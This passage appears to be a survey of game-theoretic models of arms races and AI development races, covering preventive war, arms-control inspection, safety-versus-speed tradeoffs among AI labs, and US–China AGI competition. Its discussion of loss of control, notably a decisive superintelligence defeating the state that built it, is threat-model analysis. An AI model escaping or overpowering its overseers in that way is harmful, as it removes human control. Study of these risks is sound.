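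These mistakes are more common when the rival would lose less by going to war. If it would lose only 4, the threshold falls to 10%, and nine out of ten attacks without proof are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro likewise find in their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Greater fear of the weapon also lowers the threshold. After a search has found nothing, the rival therefore decides whether to attack by comparing how likely a hidden programme still seems with the losses from war divided by the harm the weapon would do.

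They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, so a lack of evidence did little to reassure Washington. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders were more afraid of what Iraq might do with nuclear weapons, and many expected a quick and cheap war. United Nations inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by March 2003, but the United States invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

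The model explains how a government could make this mistake while reasoning correctly from its beliefs, but it does not show that the Bush administration did so. The political scientist David Lake argued in 2010 that both governments misread the evidence, and that bargaining models leave out much of what mattered. Saddam Hussein, for instance, also wanted to impress Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. The war also cost the United States far more than its leaders had expected, so their threshold for attacking was too low even by the model's assumptions.

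If secrecy is the problem, inspection seems the obvious answer. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage would also depend on detecting the projects in time.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Arms races waste resources, as wars do, so rivals should be able to agree on the same balance of power with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that they seldom do because inspections close enough to catch cheating could also reveal enough to help the inspecting state win a war. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is, what it holds and how well it is defended.

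Suppose a state will cheat on an arms agreement unless inspectors have at least a 50% chance of catching it. Its rival will attack, or demand better terms, if inspection raises its chance of winning a war by more than 20 percentage points. If completely open inspection would raise that chance by 30 points, and partial inspection by proportionally less, the state can safely allow a chance of detection of up to about 67%. Any level between 50% and 67% will support an agreement. If open inspection would instead give the rival 50 points, the safe limit is 40%, which is too low to prevent cheating, so the states have to keep arming even if both sincerely want an agreement.

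Only one side can arm in the basic model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. They find the same trade-off in Iraq after 1991, in the great-power rivalries of the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq had good reason for suspicion. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services. The month before those reports, American and British aircraft had bombed some of the services' buildings. Earlier, the Soviet Union had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each side photograph the other from the air, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. The first agreement to limit strategic missiles came in 1972, when satellites could count launchers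 without anyone entering a base. It did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count.

Better technology can therefore make agreements possible if it confirms compliance and reveals little else. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) describes the same technical problem for any successor to the Cold War treaties, since adversaries would need to prove compliance without exposing themselves to more espionage.

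### The statistics on arms races and war

None of these models implies that every arms race ends in war. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a count that seemed to show that most do if a serious dispute breaks out. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the opponents had been in an arms race beforehand.

| | Escalated to war | Did not escalate | Share that escalated |
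|---|---|---|---|
| **After an arms race** | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| **Without an arms race** | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Critics soon found problems with Wallace's method. He treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so the two world wars appeared many times. If an arms race between two countries drew in their allies, one escalation could be counted as several. His measure of arms races also multiplied the two sides' rates of growth in military spending. One state arming very fast could therefore produce a high score even if its opponent was doing little.

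In 1983 Paul Diehl re-examined whether arms races end in war. He treated pairs of states in the same dispute as a single case, and counted an arms race only if both sides' military spending had grown by an average of at least 8% a year for three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a buildup escalated to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one.

Susan Sample reexamined the disagreement in 1997 and reached a conclusion closer to Wallace's. Using more careful tests, she found that mutual buildups made escalation more likely, though by much less than in his table. Many of the apparent exceptions were disputes between states that went to war with each other within a few years. In her later work, she found a clear link between buildups and escalation among great powers before 1945 but not afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made escalation too dangerous.

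All three had looked only at states already in a dispute, so their data left out cases where an arms race had deterred one side from starting one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) therefore began with pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening rivals, and compared periods with and without an arms race. Disputes and wars were both more likely during the races, which counts against the idea that racing usually keeps the peace.

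It still does not prove that the weapons cause the wars, because rivals may arm when they expect to fight. Imagine 100 pairs of states, of which 20 are heading for a confrontation. Of those 20, 80% race and 80% go to war, and racing has no effect on which ones fight. Of the other 80, 10% race and 5% go to war, again with no connection between the two. War then follows 55% of the arms races and only 9% of the cases without one, even though the weapons caused none of the wars.

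Britain in the late 1930s fits this reply well. It rearmed because it feared Germany, and arming less would hardly have made Hitler more peaceful. Gibler and his colleagues reduced the problem by studying only rivals, so every pair in their sample was already hostile. But hostility rises and falls within a rivalry, and governments buy more weapons when it rises, so part of the problem remains.

Charles Glaser suggested asking whether a state had a better option than racing. If it did not, the danger it faced explains both the race and any war that followed. If it built more than its security required, it may have frightened its rival into a war that restraint would have avoided. This test requires judging what each government needed at the time, which the statistical studies do not measure.

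## The first models of an AI race, 2013 to 2024

In the models of preventive war, disaster comes from an attack, but a dangerous technology can also cause one by accident, and the accident may harm every competitor. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His team showed that this was improbable, but according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. The American government pressed ahead partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, and it kept taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

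Since 2013, researchers have modelled AI development as a race of this kind. Precautions lower the risk of disaster but slow the developer down, so each developer has to decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

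A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - e if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

On this scale, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 - e, so enmity equals the stake. It also equals the critical risk of the brinkmanship models, because the gap between winning and disaster is 1. A team with an enmity of 0.4 would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster rather than concede to a perfectly safe rival. If the rival's safety level is only 0.5, conceding is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the team would accept up to a 70% chance of disaster. A team is therefore willing to take more risk when its rival is less careful.

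### How far the leader cuts safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by d.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s - d.
2. By going just below that level, the follower wins and expects almost s - d.
3. By letting the leader win, the follower expects s(1 - e).
4. The follower has no reason to overtake if s(1 - e) ≥ s - d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

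The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is above 1. With more than two teams, d is the gap between the best team and the second best. The next table gives the result for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| **0.4** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
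| **0.2** | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The follower's column comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who obtain the same formula for the leader as a special case of their own model. The follower never wins, but it keeps its precautions low enough that it would win if the leader took any more precautions. At maximum enmity, the leader therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster even though it is certain to win. Doubling its lead would reduce that risk as much as halving the enmity.

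The model fixes disaster at 0 and victory at 1, so a worse disaster is represented by lower enmity, e. If victory is worth 10, defeat 0 and disaster -10, then e is 0.5 and a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If disaster is worth -100 instead, e falls to about 0.09 and the same leader takes every precaution. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore restrains the teams in this model, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) they race however large the catastrophe is.

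### Skill, the number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and his co-authors spread the teams' capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. Giving up safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so capability usually decides the race when μ is large, and risk-taking usually decides it when μ is small. As μ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

They also compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

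| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk of disaster is lower when skill matters more and when teams feel less enmity. It rises with the number of teams, except in some races where each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster in such a race is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks there, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

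More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Each of n teams then thinks it has a 1/n chance of winning. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en). A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from races where the top two teams turn out to be close in capability.

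Whether secrecy or openness about capabilities is safer depends on how much skill matters (μ). When each team knows only its own capability, a careless winner is likely only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks with μⁿ. When all capabilities are public, a small gap between the top two teams is enough to make a careless winner likely, and the chance of such a gap shrinks only with μ. Secrecy is therefore safer when μ is large. When both μ and enmity are low, openness can be safer, as in the third row of the table.

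The teams also do badly by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's average payoff. With two teams, maximum enmity, μ = 1 and public capabilities, each team expects a payoff of about 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution.

Armstrong and his co-authors drew practical advice from their model. Teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, and could reduce the number of competitors by merging. Researchers could favour technical approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time. The advice to keep progress secret is harder to apply, because secrecy may hinder the trust that lowers enmity.

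A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* raised a good objection to the claim that teams are safer not knowing their own progress. In the model, a team picks its safety level once and keeps to it, but a real laboratory could become much more careful if it discovered that its current work might cause a catastrophe. It can discover this only by knowing its own progress.

Besides the single decision, the model makes other strong assumptions: there is exactly one winner, only that winner can cause a disaster, and no team can decide to wait. It also leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would consider a rival's victory worse than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors mention this possibility but put it beyond the scope of their paper. It became important in later models of states.

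### When disclosure makes a race safer

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by using Hirshleifer's difference form, in which a state's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much that gap matters. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 60% of the time at m = 2, 77% at m = 6, and almost always if m is very large.

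Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. A small cut in one state's safety raises its chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, where m measures how decisive a small lead is. Winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity and s is the safety level. But the cut also lowers the state's payoff in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects are equal at s = 2/(em), so the states choose less safety when a small lead is more decisive. With an enmity of 0.9, they are completely safe at m = 2 and choose a safety level of 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.19 at m = 12.

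Disclosure can then make the race safer or more dangerous. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability have less reason to cut corners, because the weaker one is unlikely to win and the stronger one is already ahead. Two that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44. When decisiveness, m, is below 6, the race is safer if the states know each other's capabilities, and above 6 it is safer if each knows only its own. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher near the end, so openness about capabilities would help most at the start.

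They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure could have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and fear of falling behind cannot explain most of them, because it built them after learning that it was ahead.

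Sputnik, launched in October 1957, fits better. The United States could see that it was narrowly behind. It sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Such examples show how the mechanism might work, but they do not test it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state's precautions protect it less, so both take fewer. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, making both equally responsible for the overall risk reduces their safety level by up to 45%.

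### Developers who copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single decision with a race of many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety procedures, which costs money and takes time, or ignores them and moves faster. Developers share the income from each round's products, and the first to finish the last round wins a large prize. An unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and a regulator may catch it in any round and take away that round's income.

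The developers meet in pairs and imitate one another's strategies rather than working out their best responses. The higher the payoff from another developer's strategy, the more likely a developer is to copy it. The three strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer is safe in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round.

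Suppose that safety costs 1 per round, the market is worth 4 per round and the final prize is 10,000. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the regulator catches them in 10% of rounds. Han and colleagues use these values in their examples. If the setback risk is 52%, the average payoffs per round depend on the length of the race as follows.

| | Finish after 100 rounds | Finish after 1,000,000 rounds |
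|---|---|---|
| **Each of two safe developers** | 51 | 1.00 |
| **Unsafe against always safe** | 73 | 1.04 |
| **Unsafe against conditionally safe** | 73 | 0.96 |
| **Always safe against unsafe** | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| **Each of two unsafe developers** | 37 | 0.95 |

In both columns, a developer facing an always-safe rival does better by being unsafe, although two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. Conditional safety solves this problem only in the long race. There, an unsafe developer gains an advantage over a conditionally safe one in the first round but loses it in the second, when its rival starts to copy it. It averages 0.96 per round, less than the 1.00 that each of two conditionally safe developers earns against the other.

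In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and matters far more than the income along the way. The conditionally safe developer also turns unsafe in the second round, but it is already behind, so its rival finishes first and takes the whole prize. Retaliation comes too late, as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when one round of racing could bring a decisive advantage.

Han and colleagues work out how high the setback risk has to be for safe behaviour to spread in a short race. Let p be the setback risk and v the speed of an unsafe developer, with safe speed set at 1. Two unsafe developers share the prize v times as soon as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 - p. Two safe developers therefore do better if v(1 - p) < 1, or

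p > 1 - 1/v.

To see which strategy spreads, suppose half of the population is safe and half unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, v times as soon but only with probability 1 - p. Its total is thus 3v(1 - p) times that of the safe developer, and safe behaviour spreads only if

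p > 1 - 1/(3v).

At v = 1.5 the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though every developer would be better off if all were safe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation in that range. Above 78%, developers become safe without regulation. With more than two developers, this upper range disappears, because at least one of them is likely to be unsafe and win.

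Below 33%, they would let developers take the risk, since unsafe development has a higher average payoff even after setbacks. That advice leaves out losses to people outside the race. In the main model, a setback harms only the developer that caused it, and an extension spreads the harm among the competitors. A 30% chance of disaster can therefore look acceptable in this model when it would not be acceptable to the public.

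For long races, Han and colleagues conclude, more unusually, that governments may need to encourage risk-taking, because safe behaviour can spread even where unsafe development would give a higher payoff. When the regulator rarely catches anyone, this result depends largely on a detail of their payoff matrix. In the matrix, a conditionally safe developer that copies an unsafe rival bears no setback risk, although it behaves in the same way. With the values used above, conditionally safe developers therefore spread once the setback risk is above about 25%, while unsafe development gives a higher payoff up to about 50%. If conditionally safe developers bore the same risk as their rivals, they would spread only above about 50%, and governments would have no need to encourage risk-taking.

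The distinction between near and distant finish lines is more robust, and it means that beliefs about timing directly affect safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) warned in an earlier version, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions. Researchers have since had people play a version of this race in the laboratory.

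### Punishment and voluntary commitments

In the short race above, a fine of 100 per round on unsafe developers would make safety the better choice against any rival. But if the setback risk were 20% instead of 52%, two unsafe developers would each earn about 62 per round without the fine, compared with 51 for two safe ones. The fine would still make safety the better choice, pushing developers into a slower race that leaves them worse off.

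Han's group studied such penalties in 2021. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the group found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes can lead to overregulation. In 2022 the group proposed letting developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to be safe, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. A government could offer this arrangement without knowing the exact risk. It would still need a way to detect violations, and the fines would have to be large enough to matter to a developer close to winning.

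### When waiting makes the technology safer

Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), still a preliminary draft, lets a developer hold back a finished system until it understands the system better. Two states pass through three levels of knowledge about a technology at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk. The payoffs are 0 for winning, -e for losing and -1 for disaster, which is the 2013 scale moved down by 1.

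Suppose two states are level and each expects the other to wait until the technology is safe. Waiting gives each an even chance of losing the race, for an expected loss of e/2. If a weaker version would end the race immediately half the time, deploying it halves that expected loss but adds a risk of disaster. Waiting is better only if that risk is at least e/4. A state with an enmity of 0.3 would deploy a version with a risk below 7.5%, and one with an enmity of 0.9 would deploy a version with a risk below 22.5%.

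A small advance in safety can therefore raise the total chance of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states hold back. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, both deploy it at once, and the total chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements would bring the total down again, so a large enough advance would still help. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying the riskiest versions, in which case any improvement helps.

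In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one, which is impossible in the 2013 model when capabilities are public. In another example, a follower that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster. If it caught up with the leader, it would understand that version well enough to deploy it with a 1% risk. The follower may deploy before catching up if its enmity is high and its version has a reasonable chance of winning. It holds back if enmity is only moderate or its technology is too weak.

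Stafford and colleagues are wary of advising other countries to help a desperate follower catch up, or to help the leader get so far ahead that the follower quits. In their model, closing the gap can make a race safer or more dangerous, whereas lowering enmity never makes it more dangerous. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can last without outside enforcement because both sides gain from keeping it.

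### Compute prices and subsidies

The models so far treat capability as given, but AI developers have to buy it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power (compute) and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, as in Tullock's contest.

Performance grows with the compute a developer spends on it, raised to the power β. The developer's odds of avoiding a disaster grow with its safety compute raised to the power α, but fall with its performance raised to the power θ. A high θ means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by

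2^(α - θβ).

When the developers are identical, a higher compute price therefore makes the outcome safer exactly when θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, a developer has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and a price rise leads it to buy half as much compute, divided in the same proportions as before. With θ = 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 59%. With θ = 0.5, the chance falls to 46%, because doing less safety work lowers it more than having a less powerful system raises it. The effect of expensive chips on safety therefore has to be determined empirically, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

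Subsidies to one developer can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero, since the favoured developer no longer has serious rivals and can be careful. A small one may only make the competition closer or push the others to take more risks. If a government can afford only a modest subsidy, giving it to the more productive developer is often better, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them. These results come from numerical solutions for particular parameter values. They also assume that developers cannot leave the race and that the prize does not depend on how capable the winning system is.

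Subsidising the most safety-conscious developer usually reduces the risk if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If it is only slightly more cautious, the subsidy may do harm, because the less cautious rival will cut corners to keep up. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen suggests that subsidies for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than a change in price alone.

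### What later models changed

None of these papers estimates enmity or decisiveness for actual AI developers, or how much those developers would give up by taking safety precautions. Readers can use the papers' numbers to see how a change in one quantity affects the others, but not to estimate how likely a real disaster is.

Later researchers have dropped several of these assumptions. Some earlier models let developers choose only once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* firms keep responding to each other. In that model, research creates a danger of disaster throughout the race, not only when somebody wins, and rivals see a firm's progress only after the firm deploys its systems. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build, and the harder it is to sustain an agreement to go slowly.

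The limit on enmity has mattered most for models of states. Armstrong and his co-authors consider values of e only up to 1, and Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1 because they expect leaders to prefer a world dominated by their rival to the destruction of both countries. A government that fears permanent subjugation might not share that preference.

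## States racing for AGI: which game are they in? 2024 to 2026

### The case for racing

A government that expects defeat to be permanent has a serious argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, so that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." If the United States holds back and China does not, China gains that dominance and the United States cannot respond later. Holding back might not prevent a disaster either, because China could lose control of its own system.

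In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but give an example that shows how strong the case for it can look. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in loss of control, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Building is then half as risky as holding back. A government that cares only about national survival would build at any risk of loss of control below 20%, even though losing control could end humanity.

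Some people rank the outcomes differently. Discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. A government with his preferences would have a much lower critical risk.

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line, in which the dominant country will gain overwhelming economic and military advantages. But NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, complains that the plan mentions China only twice and says little about its political aims. The plan therefore makes this argument less strongly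 than Aschenbrenner's essays do.

American politicians have since used this argument to oppose regulation. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI rules into law would make the United States "lose the race to China" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). His claim assumes that China is racing too, which some researchers doubt.

### The same premise turned against the race

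Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it, then ask what else would follow.

A rival that expects to be at the mercy of the United States has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds, as in the models of preventive war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or rivals might expect to win themselves, but that implies a race too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

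Better security would not solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, rivals will keep up and the project gains little, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on AI races in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

A decisive technology would also be harder to control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the state that built it. Its abilities would have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival, which would leave researchers little time to develop and test ways of controlling it.

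Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so a victory meant to protect American democracy could end it. That risk is probably less of a deterrent than war or loss of control, because a president who expects to be one of them may not count it as a loss.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think even imperfect verification would be enough.

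The result is sensitive to the payoff a state gets from holding back while its rival races. If that payoff falls from 0 to -80, as the fear of permanent subjugation would suggest, the required trust rises to 91%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that mutual racing would be nearly as bad. If its payoff is -70, the required trust falls to 56%. The result therefore depends on how much safer a state becomes by racing when its rival is racing.

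They also assume that states want security rather than dominance, so a state has little to gain from winning if its rival is holding back. Suppose instead that a more ambitious state values dominance 10 points above mutual restraint and loss of control 90 points below it. That state will race against a restrained rival whenever the risk of losing control is below 10%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

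Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification than the history of arms control would suggest. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections often fail because they reveal too much about a state's defences. An agreement on AI in general would have this problem, since armies and businesses use the same systems. A superintelligence project would be easier to single out, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites and could be kept apart from military computing. Katzke and Futerman concede that their case weakens if developers learn to train across many sites or with far less computing power.

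### When racing stops being the dominant strategy

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model that allows for either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace, which is restraint, and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

The first country to build AGI gets A, and the second gets B, which is lower but still positive because AGI will spread. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c when AGI arrives, which represents misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

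Suppose the rival holds back. Restraint is worth (A + B)/2, and racing is worth (1 - x)A + xB - c. Racing is therefore better when

(1/2 - x)(A - B) > c.

The left-hand side is the gain from racing, g, which equals the stake multiplied by the increase in the country's chance of being first.

If the rival races, the country loses c whatever it does, so c cancels out and racing is better by g. Racing is therefore always the best response to racing. If g is larger than c, racing is also the best response to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

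With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The next table compares a shared cost below 16 with one above it.

| Outcome for one country | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone** | 66 | 46 |
| **Mutual restraint** | 60 | 60 |
| **Mutual racing** | 50 | 30 |
| **Restraint alone** | 34 | 14 |

Here the earlier formula for the trust that restraint requires reduces to g/c, which is 53% at a cost of 30 and 10% at a cost of 160. A larger shared catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier in this model, although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* disputes that conclusion.

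Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however great the harm, because a second racer does not increase the danger. If it did, and the extra harm exceeded g, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks. Suppose instead that one country puts the loss at 30 and the other puts it at 10. The less worried country races whatever the other does. If the more worried country knows this, it races too, even though it would prefer that both hold back. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough to prevent a race. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

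### The RAND model over time

In the second version of the model, countries choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Until it does, countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

If each country has to keep the same pace throughout, restraint can survive in a prisoner's dilemma only if mutual restraint brings a country higher interim returns than being the only one to race. With g = 16 and c = 10, those returns must be higher by at least 0.7 per round if h is 10%, and by at least 6 if h is 50%. It is not obvious why a slower country would earn more, although hurried products might fail more often.

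Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both hold back until one races, and then both race until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same at any pace, the cheat gains g only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, which happens with probability h. Otherwise the rival catches up, but both still pay c in the end. Restraint is therefore worthwhile as long as

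hg < c.

With g = 16 and c = 10, this holds if the chance h of AGI arriving in the next round is below 62.5%. In the single-round game, h is 100%. If interim returns were higher under mutual restraint than under mutual racing, restraint would be possible at a somewhat higher h.

Slow detection and a belief that AGI is close both raise h, and governments with that belief have the least reason to rely on retaliation. The model probably understates this problem because h doesn't depend on what the countries do. A country that raced would presumably bring AGI closer and leave its rival less time to react.

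*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models a different form of competition between the United States and China, a single-round game in which each can sabotage the other's progress. Cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, which leaves both countries poorer than if neither had sabotaged the other.

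Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition intensifies the rivalry. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition helps to sustain restraint. The results may differ because successful sabotage or a wonder weapon could leave the victim unable to retaliate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

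### Four worlds

In the RAND model, an accelerated race lowers both countries' payoffs even if the careful country wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, so restraint by one state reduces the danger to both. Their May 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Two states either race or pause, and the game depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
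- The winner's advantage, W, is the stake when a safe victory is worth 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is measured on the same scale, so C = 3 means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(-Δ/σ)), which is Hirshleifer's difference form. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in effective capability, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that wins after pausing causes no catastrophe.

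Comparing each state's payoffs from pausing and racing gives four worlds.

| World | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Pauses | Pauses |
| **Trust** | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does |
| **Subversion** | Pauses | Races |
| **Preemption** | Races | Races |

Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races and the other pauses, the racing state wins 82% of the time. With C = 3, the payoffs are:

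| Outcome for one state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Mutual pause** | 0.50 |
| **Racing alone** | 0.33 |
| **Mutual racing** | -0.03 |
| **Pausing alone** | -0.19 |

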